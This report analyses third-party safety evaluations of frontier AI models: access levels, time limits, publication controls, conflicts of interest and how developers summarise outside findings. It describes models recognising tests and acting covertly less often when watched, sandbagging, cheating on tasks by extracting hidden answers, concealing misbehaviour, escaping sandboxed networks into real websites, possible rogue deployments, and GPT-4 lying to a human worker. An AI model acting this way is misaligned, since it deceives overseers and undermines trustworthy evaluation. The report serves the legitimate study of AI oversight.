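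Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of it from users. This reasoning proved important when Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to doubt the good result.

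How much the chain of thought reveals depends on how the developer trained the model. If a developer sees alarming reasoning during training and responds by adding examples of nicer reasoning, the model may learn to write nicer reasoning without changing its behaviour. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a company could do this repeatedly, for a sensible reason each time, until the effect was hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its thoughts. An evaluator cannot rule this out by questioning the finished model, and needs a record of what the developer changed and why.

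Developers can also help outside testers interpret their findings by sharing internal results, but they sometimes share very little. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is useful only to a reader who already trusts OpenAI.

Some limits come from the evaluator's own effort and budget. In an AI Security Institute test of models attacking a simulated computer network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million could have concluded that the models could do no better. A score limited by budget can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, and OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound.

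### Tests that the model recognizes

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with than a short deadline, because a longer test may only give the model more chances to recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the reasoning was edited, 24.2% need not be the rate that customers would see in ordinary use. But the experiment shows that o3 acted covertly less often when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, which makes test results look too favourable.

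Counting how often a model mentions a test doesn't fully correct for this. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, but spoken awareness in only 0.8%. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo cautioned, in remarks quoted by Forkast, that the model might be less aware of the test or that its awareness might be less visible. The drop makes the results more trustworthy only if the model is less aware.

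Apollo recommends that evaluators be able to see the model's internal activity and use any tool the developer has for suppressing evaluation awareness. When Anthropic used such a tool to suppress the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. An outside evaluator with access only to the models' answers couldn't have run that experiment.

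Models can also spoil a measurement by cheating. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, and the unedited chain of thought. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That may well be right, but the judgement rested partly on other benchmark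 scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make such differences easier to describe. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | The model's answers and chain of thought; checkpoints and versions without safeguards; basic facts about training and internal tests; at least 20 business days | Basic assurance. The evaluator will probably find only obvious weaknesses |
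| AL2 ("grey-box") | Fine-tuning; word probabilities; responses of the safety filters; a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | More reliable estimates of what the model can do, and targeted tests of its safeguards |
| AL3 ("white-box") | The model's full internal activity; custom training methods; detailed information about training data; complete internal test reports; more than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimate of the model's limits, with a check on the developer's own reported results |

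They regard AL1 as the minimum under the EU Code, suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. They think developers could meet AL2 now, and they reserve AL3 for large jumps in capability or cases where the release decision depends on the result. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed frontier model. The levels are based on public information and on an interpretation of the Code that others may not share.

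Almost all the tests in the table of testing periods were too short to meet AL1, even where the evaluator had some of the privileges of a higher level. Extra access in one respect does not necessarily make up for a shortage in another. An evaluator with the entire training dataset may still miss a hidden backdoor that would show up in the model's internal activity, and an evaluator with three working days will not get through the dataset. A reader who learns that an outside organization had "deep access" to a model should therefore ask how long that access lasted.

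### Harm before release

Companies use their most capable models internally before selling them, often to write code and do research, so even a good test just before release can come too late. By then, a model could already have sabotaged the company's research or tampered with its monitoring. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote in remarks quoted by Axios. He argued that a smart misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal testing.

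Evidence of scheming may also have disappeared by the time the final version is tested. Apollo Research reasons that a scheming model escapes detection in its final version only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure to interpret. An earlier checkpoint might have been less skilled at this or had reasoning that was easier to interpret, so testing throughout training would give evaluators a chance to catch the tendency before the model learned to hide it. Apollo is very uncertain whether this will happen, has seen no such model outside the laboratory, and intends to offer these assessments itself. Trying this is still reasonable, since testing checkpoints in parallel with training need not delay a release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also suggested testing at intervals across a model's life, for instance when a model in training exceeds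 the previous best or when a released model gains new tools.

METR got the most access for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it read their internal models' chains of thought and non-public information. METR also prepared private reports for each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised it on the agreements. The main conclusion in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation.

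No test of a finished model could have supported that conclusion, because it depends on how well each company watches its agents and on how the models are designed. METR learned that the companies' most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought has a good chance of noticing a complicated plan. METR says the breadth and depth of its access let it limit the risk without the caveats of its earlier work. Some of the evidence still came from the companies, including their statements that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible. METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026.

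### Why developers set limits

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. Detailed outputs can expose trade secrets, since a skilled analyst can work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Malicious users could do harm with a version that lacks safeguards, and leaked notes on how to defeat a safety filter would help attackers. Supporting testers also takes staff time.

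Developers need different protections for different kinds of secrets. Apollo Research points out that training data and chains of thought are valuable to a competitor mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect them by making evaluators work on its own computers and limiting how much they can copy out. An evaluator could remember a detail of the training algorithm and reveal it in a sentence. Technical controls can't prevent that, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. For a first trial, a developer could share data only from an old training run. Financial auditors and chip factories already handle comparable secrets.

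Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have reason to keep their test questions private. If the developer runs the test, the model stays private but the developer sees the questions, and a later model might learn the answers in training. Running the test from outside protects the questions but requires the developer to give the evaluator access to its model. Secure computing methods could in principle protect both the model and the questions, but Charnock and colleagues consider the current tools too inefficient and cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

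Events in 2026 strengthened the security argument. In a test that the AI Security Institute began on 25 July, models went beyond the simulated network they were supposed to attack and used real accounts and services on the internet. The institute identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. It had allowed internet access and switched off the model's cybersecurity filters to make the test realistic, but had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet. At Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website. In response, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it agrees the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests.

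Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. It believed they had not reached sensitive information.

These incidents justify strict conditions for dangerous tests. They are a weaker argument for excluding outside testers, because the models that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July did so during OpenAI's own safety testing. They don't justify short deadlines either, since a hurried tester is presumably more likely to configure a network badly. Making a test more realistic by switching off safeguards and giving the model ordinary tools makes it better at finding hazards, but also makes the test itself more hazardous.

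### Valid tests and overstretched testers

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators state which claim a test is meant to support and give evidence that the result is valid. To estimate how capable a model is, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably assemble. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should use the best attack available to a realistic adversary, because withstanding a weak attack doesn't show that the safeguards would withstand a stronger one.

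Evaluators should also check for things that distort scores, such as refusals, cheating, sandbagging, broken tasks and questions the model has seen before. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, such checks lowered the estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

This advice is sensible and would make a narrow test harder to mistake for a broad one. But evaluators need the developer's help to follow much of it. OpenAI promised to share guidance on getting the best performance from its models and to provide reasoning traces where evaluators need them, but it set no minimum testing time. The playbook also doesn't settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, where evaluation awareness does the most damage.

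Good tests are becoming more expensive too. Axios reported in July 2026 that evaluators were struggling to keep up with the pace of releases and the cost of computing. Models already score so highly on many routine cybersecurity tests that the results no longer distinguish them. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder test, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

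Money may be less of an obstacle for METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. More staff and computing power would let an evaluator run more tests at once in a three-day period, but would help less with the work that slowed METR down on o1-preview, because METR had to see how the model failed after one round of repairs before starting the next.

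## Who decides what outside testers may publish, and on whom do they depend?

Deeper access usually comes with tighter control over publication, because developers want to check more of a report when the evaluator has seen more of their secrets. In the simple model, access raises d, the chance that a test finds a hazard, while this control can lower p, the chance that the public hears about it. Evaluators also depend on developers to invite them back, which may affect what they write even when their contract doesn't restrict it.

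### What the contracts allow

A contract can restrict an outside report in several ways, each with a legitimate purpose.

| Instrument | Legitimate purpose | How it could hide a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Protects trade secrets and details that would help attackers | The evaluator may be unable to say what it found, or even that it did the work |
| Advance review | Catches accidental leaks and factual errors | The developer can press for softer wording before outsiders see the original |
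| Approval of non-public evidence | Lets a developer share sensitive facts without losing control of them | The developer can hold back the facts that a damaging conclusion needs |
| Redaction right | Removes a secret without stopping the whole report | The missing passage may be the one that matters, and readers may not know it is missing |
| Publication delay | Gives the developer time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it | The finding comes out after people have already adopted the product |

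Under the standard agreement behind METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. The two sides informally understood that the review would look only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

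METR could still publish anything that depended only on public information. That freedom is less useful than it sounds, because the unedited chain of thought and OpenAI's reports of internal incidents, which were not public, made the evaluation more informative than an ordinary customer's test. It is also unclear why checking for trade secrets required a communications team as well as lawyers.

OpenAI had a similar right to approve METR's (2025) published review of its gpt-oss experiments, and it also removed material from METR's report on GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that OpenAI cut details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. The cuts may still have mattered to readers who wanted to check those conclusions, since the extracts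 were part of the evidence.

Anthropic had even broader powers when METR reviewed the section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report. It could redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, veto publication, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR judged that Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate the company's research was inadequate. That evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and the most reassuring answer they could choose was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR published the review on 8 May.

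This is good evidence that Anthropic will let an evaluator embarrass it. But METR also agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, so the case can't show how Anthropic would respond if a reviewer rejected its main conclusion. An unused veto can still matter. If a developer would block half of all damaging findings, even a thorough test (d = 0.9) leaves the risk in the simple model at 5.8% instead of 1.1%, and outsiders might never notice. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so a vetoed report would have been conspicuously missing.

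METR's review came out about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, too late to influence the release. Little of this delay was due to the contract, because METR began its official review only on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. The delay also helped METR's analysis, which could cite months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research.

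Advance review also affected METR's main text. Anthropic had written that none of the surveyed employees believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it dropped the complaint from its updated review and explained the change in an appendix. The correction would make Anthropic's report more accurate, but readers who skipped METR's appendix would not learn that METR had found the error.

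Redactions are easier to trust when an outsider has seen the missing text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR five passages it had removed from the public version of the report. METR considered whether Anthropic had given the right reasons for the cuts, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the cuts largely reasonable. However, one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR did not apply the same check to what Anthropic had told it in private correspondence.

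Evaluators also set their own rules. METR (2026) tells staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. Staff use animal codenames for unreleased models, and only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes. Staff should not confirm that METR lacks access to something, because this helps others guess what it does have. These rules probably make developers more willing to share information, but they also mean that a METR researcher who learns in confidence that a company's public claim is misleading cannot simply correct it publicly.

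### Approving the evidence but not the report

METR tried to keep control of the conclusions in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI decided which of their own non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication to notify them, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

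This arrangement protects an evaluator's wording better than its ability to publish evidence. If a damaging conclusion depends on a fact that the company won't release, the evaluator has to either publish the conclusion without its main support or omit the conclusion.

METR also disclosed that any company could withdraw silently before approving its information, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR links such choices to its need for good working relationships, and it stands by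 its conclusions. Leaving out a claim that one cannot defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify because a buyer or a regulator may want to know which company is more careful.

A METR staff member who had just run the exercise described its practical difficulties on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to work out the structure of its argument in advance, and every question had to relate obviously to misalignment risk. METR could ask whether a model's design let it think in something other than readable language, but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff looked at the answers before METR received them. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints and having to ask, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

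For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the companies' answers. When the group could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many new considerations. Confidentiality can therefore lower d as well as p, because fewer people can notice what the evaluators missed.

METR's terms did not improve steadily. OpenAI gained the right to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation a month after the May report, and it did not announce its new terms for embedded assessors until November.

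### Access and the fear of losing it

Developers mostly decide whether to invite an outside evaluator, which one, and for how long. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as something for its member companies to use "where appropriate".

OpenAI had this discretion when it invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about how it had put together the data and noted that the data was incomplete. They had six days in all, and METR (2026) believes the broader data greatly strengthened its report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says at the start that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where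 the text says so. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* called the forthcoming report "independent". The phrase "independence by permission", from the observer of Meta's election research, fits better because OpenAI was generous in extending the visit but could have refused.

One critic of the evaluators has written that unnamed insiders say they cannot publicly oppose AI companies without losing access to the companies' models. The claim is second-hand, and the critic gives no example of a developer cutting anyone off. METR's account of the May report supports it indirectly to some extent, because METR says its relationships with companies influenced its judgement. A commenter on that account concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

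The published record offers some evidence against the claim. METR's *Updates* show that Anthropic kept working with METR after the critical reviews of March and May 2026. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. METR has also announced that its staff found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. So the best-known evaluator can publish technical criticism and keep its access. A smaller evaluator might be easier to replace, and the published record leaves out any criticisms that evaluators decided not to make. The fear of retaliation is plausible, but there are no documented cases.

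### Money, products and staff

METR accepts no payment from developers and no donations from their employees, but developers do give it free tokens, which can be worth a lot. Attackers who stole one of METR's API keys in March 2026 used $600,000 in free credits from a developer, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. With $71 million in funding commitments, METR could probably replace credits on that scale if a developer withdrew them. It could not buy early access to an unreleased model, so that access probably gives developers more leverage than the credits do.

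Apollo Research generally charges market rates, so it has paying clients, as rating agencies do. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result and bars staff from taking part in evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules remove the most direct reason to flatter a client, but the hope of another contract remains, and an evaluator of frontier models has few possible customers.

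Some evaluators have much wider businesses. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations concentrate on performance and don't measure, for instance, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. The criticism may be fair, but it also helps sell Booz Allen's services. When the organization buying an AI system pays for the test, the evaluator has a reason to satisfy the buyer rather than the developer. But the evaluator still has a conflict of interest if it also sells software or consulting that the buyer will need only if it buys the system.

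Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small field. METR's founder came from OpenAI, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended.

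AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluate their models. This is partly true, since someone who has trained a frontier model has a better idea of where its weaknesses might be. Moves from evaluators to developers are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

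### Assessing one's own methods

An organization that helps develop a safety method may later have to judge whether the method works. Financial auditors call this a self-review threat. It can arise even if no money changes hands, because people tend to defend their own work.

Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to stress-test the company's anti-scheming training, and has since tested OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for scheming. If the training turned out to have made models better at recognizing tests but no more honest, Apollo would have to report a flaw in a method it had helped examine, and explain why it had not found the flaw earlier. But Apollo's role was to look for weaknesses, and its experiment with OpenAI on o3's evaluation awareness gave people a reason to doubt favourable results. The joint work probably made Apollo a better judge of this kind of training, but a second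 evaluator that took no part in the work should check Apollo's verdict.

METR has a similar problem. It developed an early version of the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as their models' measured capabilities grow, and many developers have adopted policies based on it. When METR writes that GPT-5.6 Sol does not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy, it is applying a kind of rule that it helped to invent. Even if METR is very good at judging whether a model crosses such a threshold, it is less well placed to judge whether thresholds are a sensible way to manage the risk. METR also gave OpenAI 17 recommendations on the gpt-oss experiments. If OpenAI changed a method in response and METR later assessed that method, METR would be reviewing its own advice.

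### FrontierMath

A well-documented case of hidden dependence comes from a research collaboration rather than safety testing. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing frontier models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but did not say that OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions.

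Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this either. They had signed confidentiality agreements of their own and followed strict rules to keep the problems from leaking, such as not e-mailing them. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* made the complaint public in January 2025. A member of Epoch's staff replied there that the lack of transparency had been a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. The staff member also disclosed that OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

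Epoch's staff member mentioned a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, for checking OpenAI's scores independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that this set was still being developed, and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% score OpenAI had announced for o3. Epoch later described a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

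The mathematician believed that the score was genuine, and nobody in the discussion produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But a developer that can run a test as often as it likes can benefit without training on the problems, by comparing experimental models and pursuing whatever scores best. People who thought that only Epoch could run the test therefore trusted it more than the arrangement justified.

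The contract was only partly to blame, since Epoch says it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work but did not do so systematically. Secrecy about a relationship can do more damage than secrecy about technology, because readers cannot allow for an interest they don't know about. METR's reports on OpenAI's models include notes on independence, which at least give readers a chance to allow for METR's relationship with OpenAI.

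### Suspicion from the other side

In 2026 critics also attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible and has long supported work on AI risk. Curi reports that they singled out individuals at METR and elsewhere, and that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. An evaluator who believes in catastrophic risk might exaggerate the danger, while one close to the developers might play it down.

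METR's donors include funders with roots in effective altruism, such as Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, but also the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR doesn't seem determined to raise the alarm, since it judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be very low and GPT-5.6 Sol to be not far beyond its rivals. An evaluator's convictions can still influence which questions it asks. METR concentrates on whether people could lose control of AI, and someone more worried about errors in patient records would choose different tests.

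The proposed alternatives also have conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. A rival would have strong reason to look hard for faults, but a developer would be especially reluctant to show a rival its training data.

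## How do developers present outside work, and how is it read?

Even when an evaluator is free to publish, the developer strongly influences how much trust the work brings, because its system card and launch post reach more people than the evaluator's report.

### GPT-4 and the supposed audit

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR later that year. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself to new servers and keep itself running without human help. Its staff connected the model to simple software that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. They then tested it on tasks such as planning a phishing attack on a particular person and hiring a human worker online. The best-remembered result is that GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker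 it had a vision impairment, to explain why it needed help with a test meant to keep out robots. In these preliminary experiments, the versions ARC tested could not replicate on their own.

OpenAI was frank about the limits of this work in GPT-4's system card, which *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, and OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in these areas had limited the earlier versions' ability to seek power. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge these risks, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for this. It also stated in the card that taking part in the red-teaming was not an endorsement of OpenAI's policies or deployment plans.

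A careful reader of the card thus had no reason to think that ARC had approved GPT-4, but OpenAI was talking about audits elsewhere. It wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published three weeks before the release, that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI engaged outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" before every release. Anyone who knew that ARC had tested GPT-4 could easily have concluded that this was the audit. METR's plans may have added to the confusion, since it was developing procedures for future auditors and discussing with AI companies whether it might become a regular outside evaluator.

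By the end of May 2024, METR had publicly corrected the mistake. Besides the lack of access, it gave two reasons why nobody should call its work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. A confidentiality agreement covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to inform the decision to release, either. Readers could learn from the card's passage on access that the test was incomplete, but not that ARC had no right to report a bad result itself. In the simple model, OpenAI had disclosed a reason to think d was low, and METR's correction added a reason to think p was low too.

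The correction appeared on LessWrong, where AI safety researchers were likely to see it but senators were unlikely to. METR's website doesn't include it in its list of updates. The site still lists "GPT-4 and Claude" among METR's model evaluation reports, with the same "partnership" label as its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers who don't open the entries can't tell an informal pilot from a later, more thorough test.

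### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and METR (2026) published a summary of its tests the same day. METR had used the model for 10 business days and set it five kinds of task to find out whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that the summary did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could edit METR's draft, but METR signed off on the final text, which also appears in the system card.

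Most readers will see a shorter version. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace the company's researchers and that internal measures show no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of development. It adds that "external testing produced findings consistent with this determination". Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is even briefer on this point. Its introduction mentions that outside evaluators, including METR and a company called Frontier Design, tested the model before release.

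| Document | Names the evaluator? | States time and access? | Keeps METR's caveats? | Connection with the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's summary, also in the system card | Yes | Yes | Yes | METR did not set out to verify any policy threshold |
| Executive summary, on AI research | No | No | No | Outside findings agree with Anthropic's own conclusion |
| Introduction to the launch post | Yes | No | No | Testing took place before release |

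All three descriptions are accurate, but the launch post moves directly from the outside evaluators to the model's record score on what Anthropic calls its "automated behavioral audit", a set of simulated scenarios that tests alignment. Anthropic runs this test itself, and METR made no claim about alignment, but a hurried reader could take it for an audit by METR. The technology site VentureBeat repeated the word in the summary line of Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, which said that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in this "audit". VentureBeat did attribute the result to Anthropic, which could have alerted readers that the audit was not independent.

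Anthropic tends to describe outside results as "consistent with" its own. It wrote in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, and in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment. Both summaries name METR, unlike the one for Opus 5.5. But METR's list of evaluations has no entry for any of these models, so a reader who wants METR's caveats has to look for them in Anthropic's documents.

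Saying that a test result is "consistent with" a reassuring conclusion is weak support, because the same is true of almost any test that finds nothing alarming. In the simple model, if a test with only a 10% chance of detecting a hazard found nothing, the estimated risk would fall from 10% to 9.1%, yet the result would still be "consistent with" the AI being safe. To judge how much a result supports the conclusion, readers need to know how likely the test was to find a hazard if there was one.

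An evaluator can also agree with a developer's main conclusion and reject part of the argument for it. Six weeks after the release, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen far more for this review, including a private version of the risk report. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The review covered earlier models, so it doesn't contradict the Opus 5.5 card. But a company could have summarized the review in the same words used for the September test, and readers would have missed the most important disagreement.

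### GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon

METR's June 2026 post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually open about the evaluation's weaknesses, but it does not state how long METR had access.

In the post, METR also considered it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour by the model, because the company would then probably notice something worse. METR had seen the model cheat, and incidents that OpenAI shared showed the model concealing misbehaviour. A developer could easily quote the reassurance accurately but leave out the misbehaviour that prompted it.

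METR's reasoning also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Anthropic reported in its launch post that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. That may be an improvement, but an outsider can't tell from test scores whether the model has instead learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling that out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

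OpenAI keeps more control over its system cards than Anthropic exercised over METR's summary of Opus 5.5. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI said it had the final say over their contents. It sometimes writes its own summary of an evaluator's findings and shows it to the evaluator before publication. The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 also treat the terms themselves as confidential, so an evaluator may need permission to describe the conditions of its work. OpenAI has evidently given METR that permission, since METR included the same note on independence in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

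Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) instead has a general section called "Independent External Safety Testing" and further sections with the same title under weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. This arrangement is good because readers can see at once which hazards outsiders examined. The part that measures capabilities relevant to loss of control has no such section, although the general one may cover that risk. METR specializes in loss of control, and none of the 15 evaluations it lists is of a Google model.

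The first users of Gemini 4 Argon had to decide how far to trust it before they could read Google's public account of its safety. Google gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September, as Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, but did not publish its safety post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), until 13 October.

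### Details that change a result

A developer can also influence readers through the technical details it chooses to report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They chose these three reports for being among the most detailed at the time. None of the three fully described how the developer had tried to get the best performance from its model, or specified what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

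One of their examples is a SecureBio test that asks a model to find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later ran its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at this than o1. OpenAI did state which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this was hardly deception. But a developer can use a respected outside organization's test without running it the way that organization would advise.

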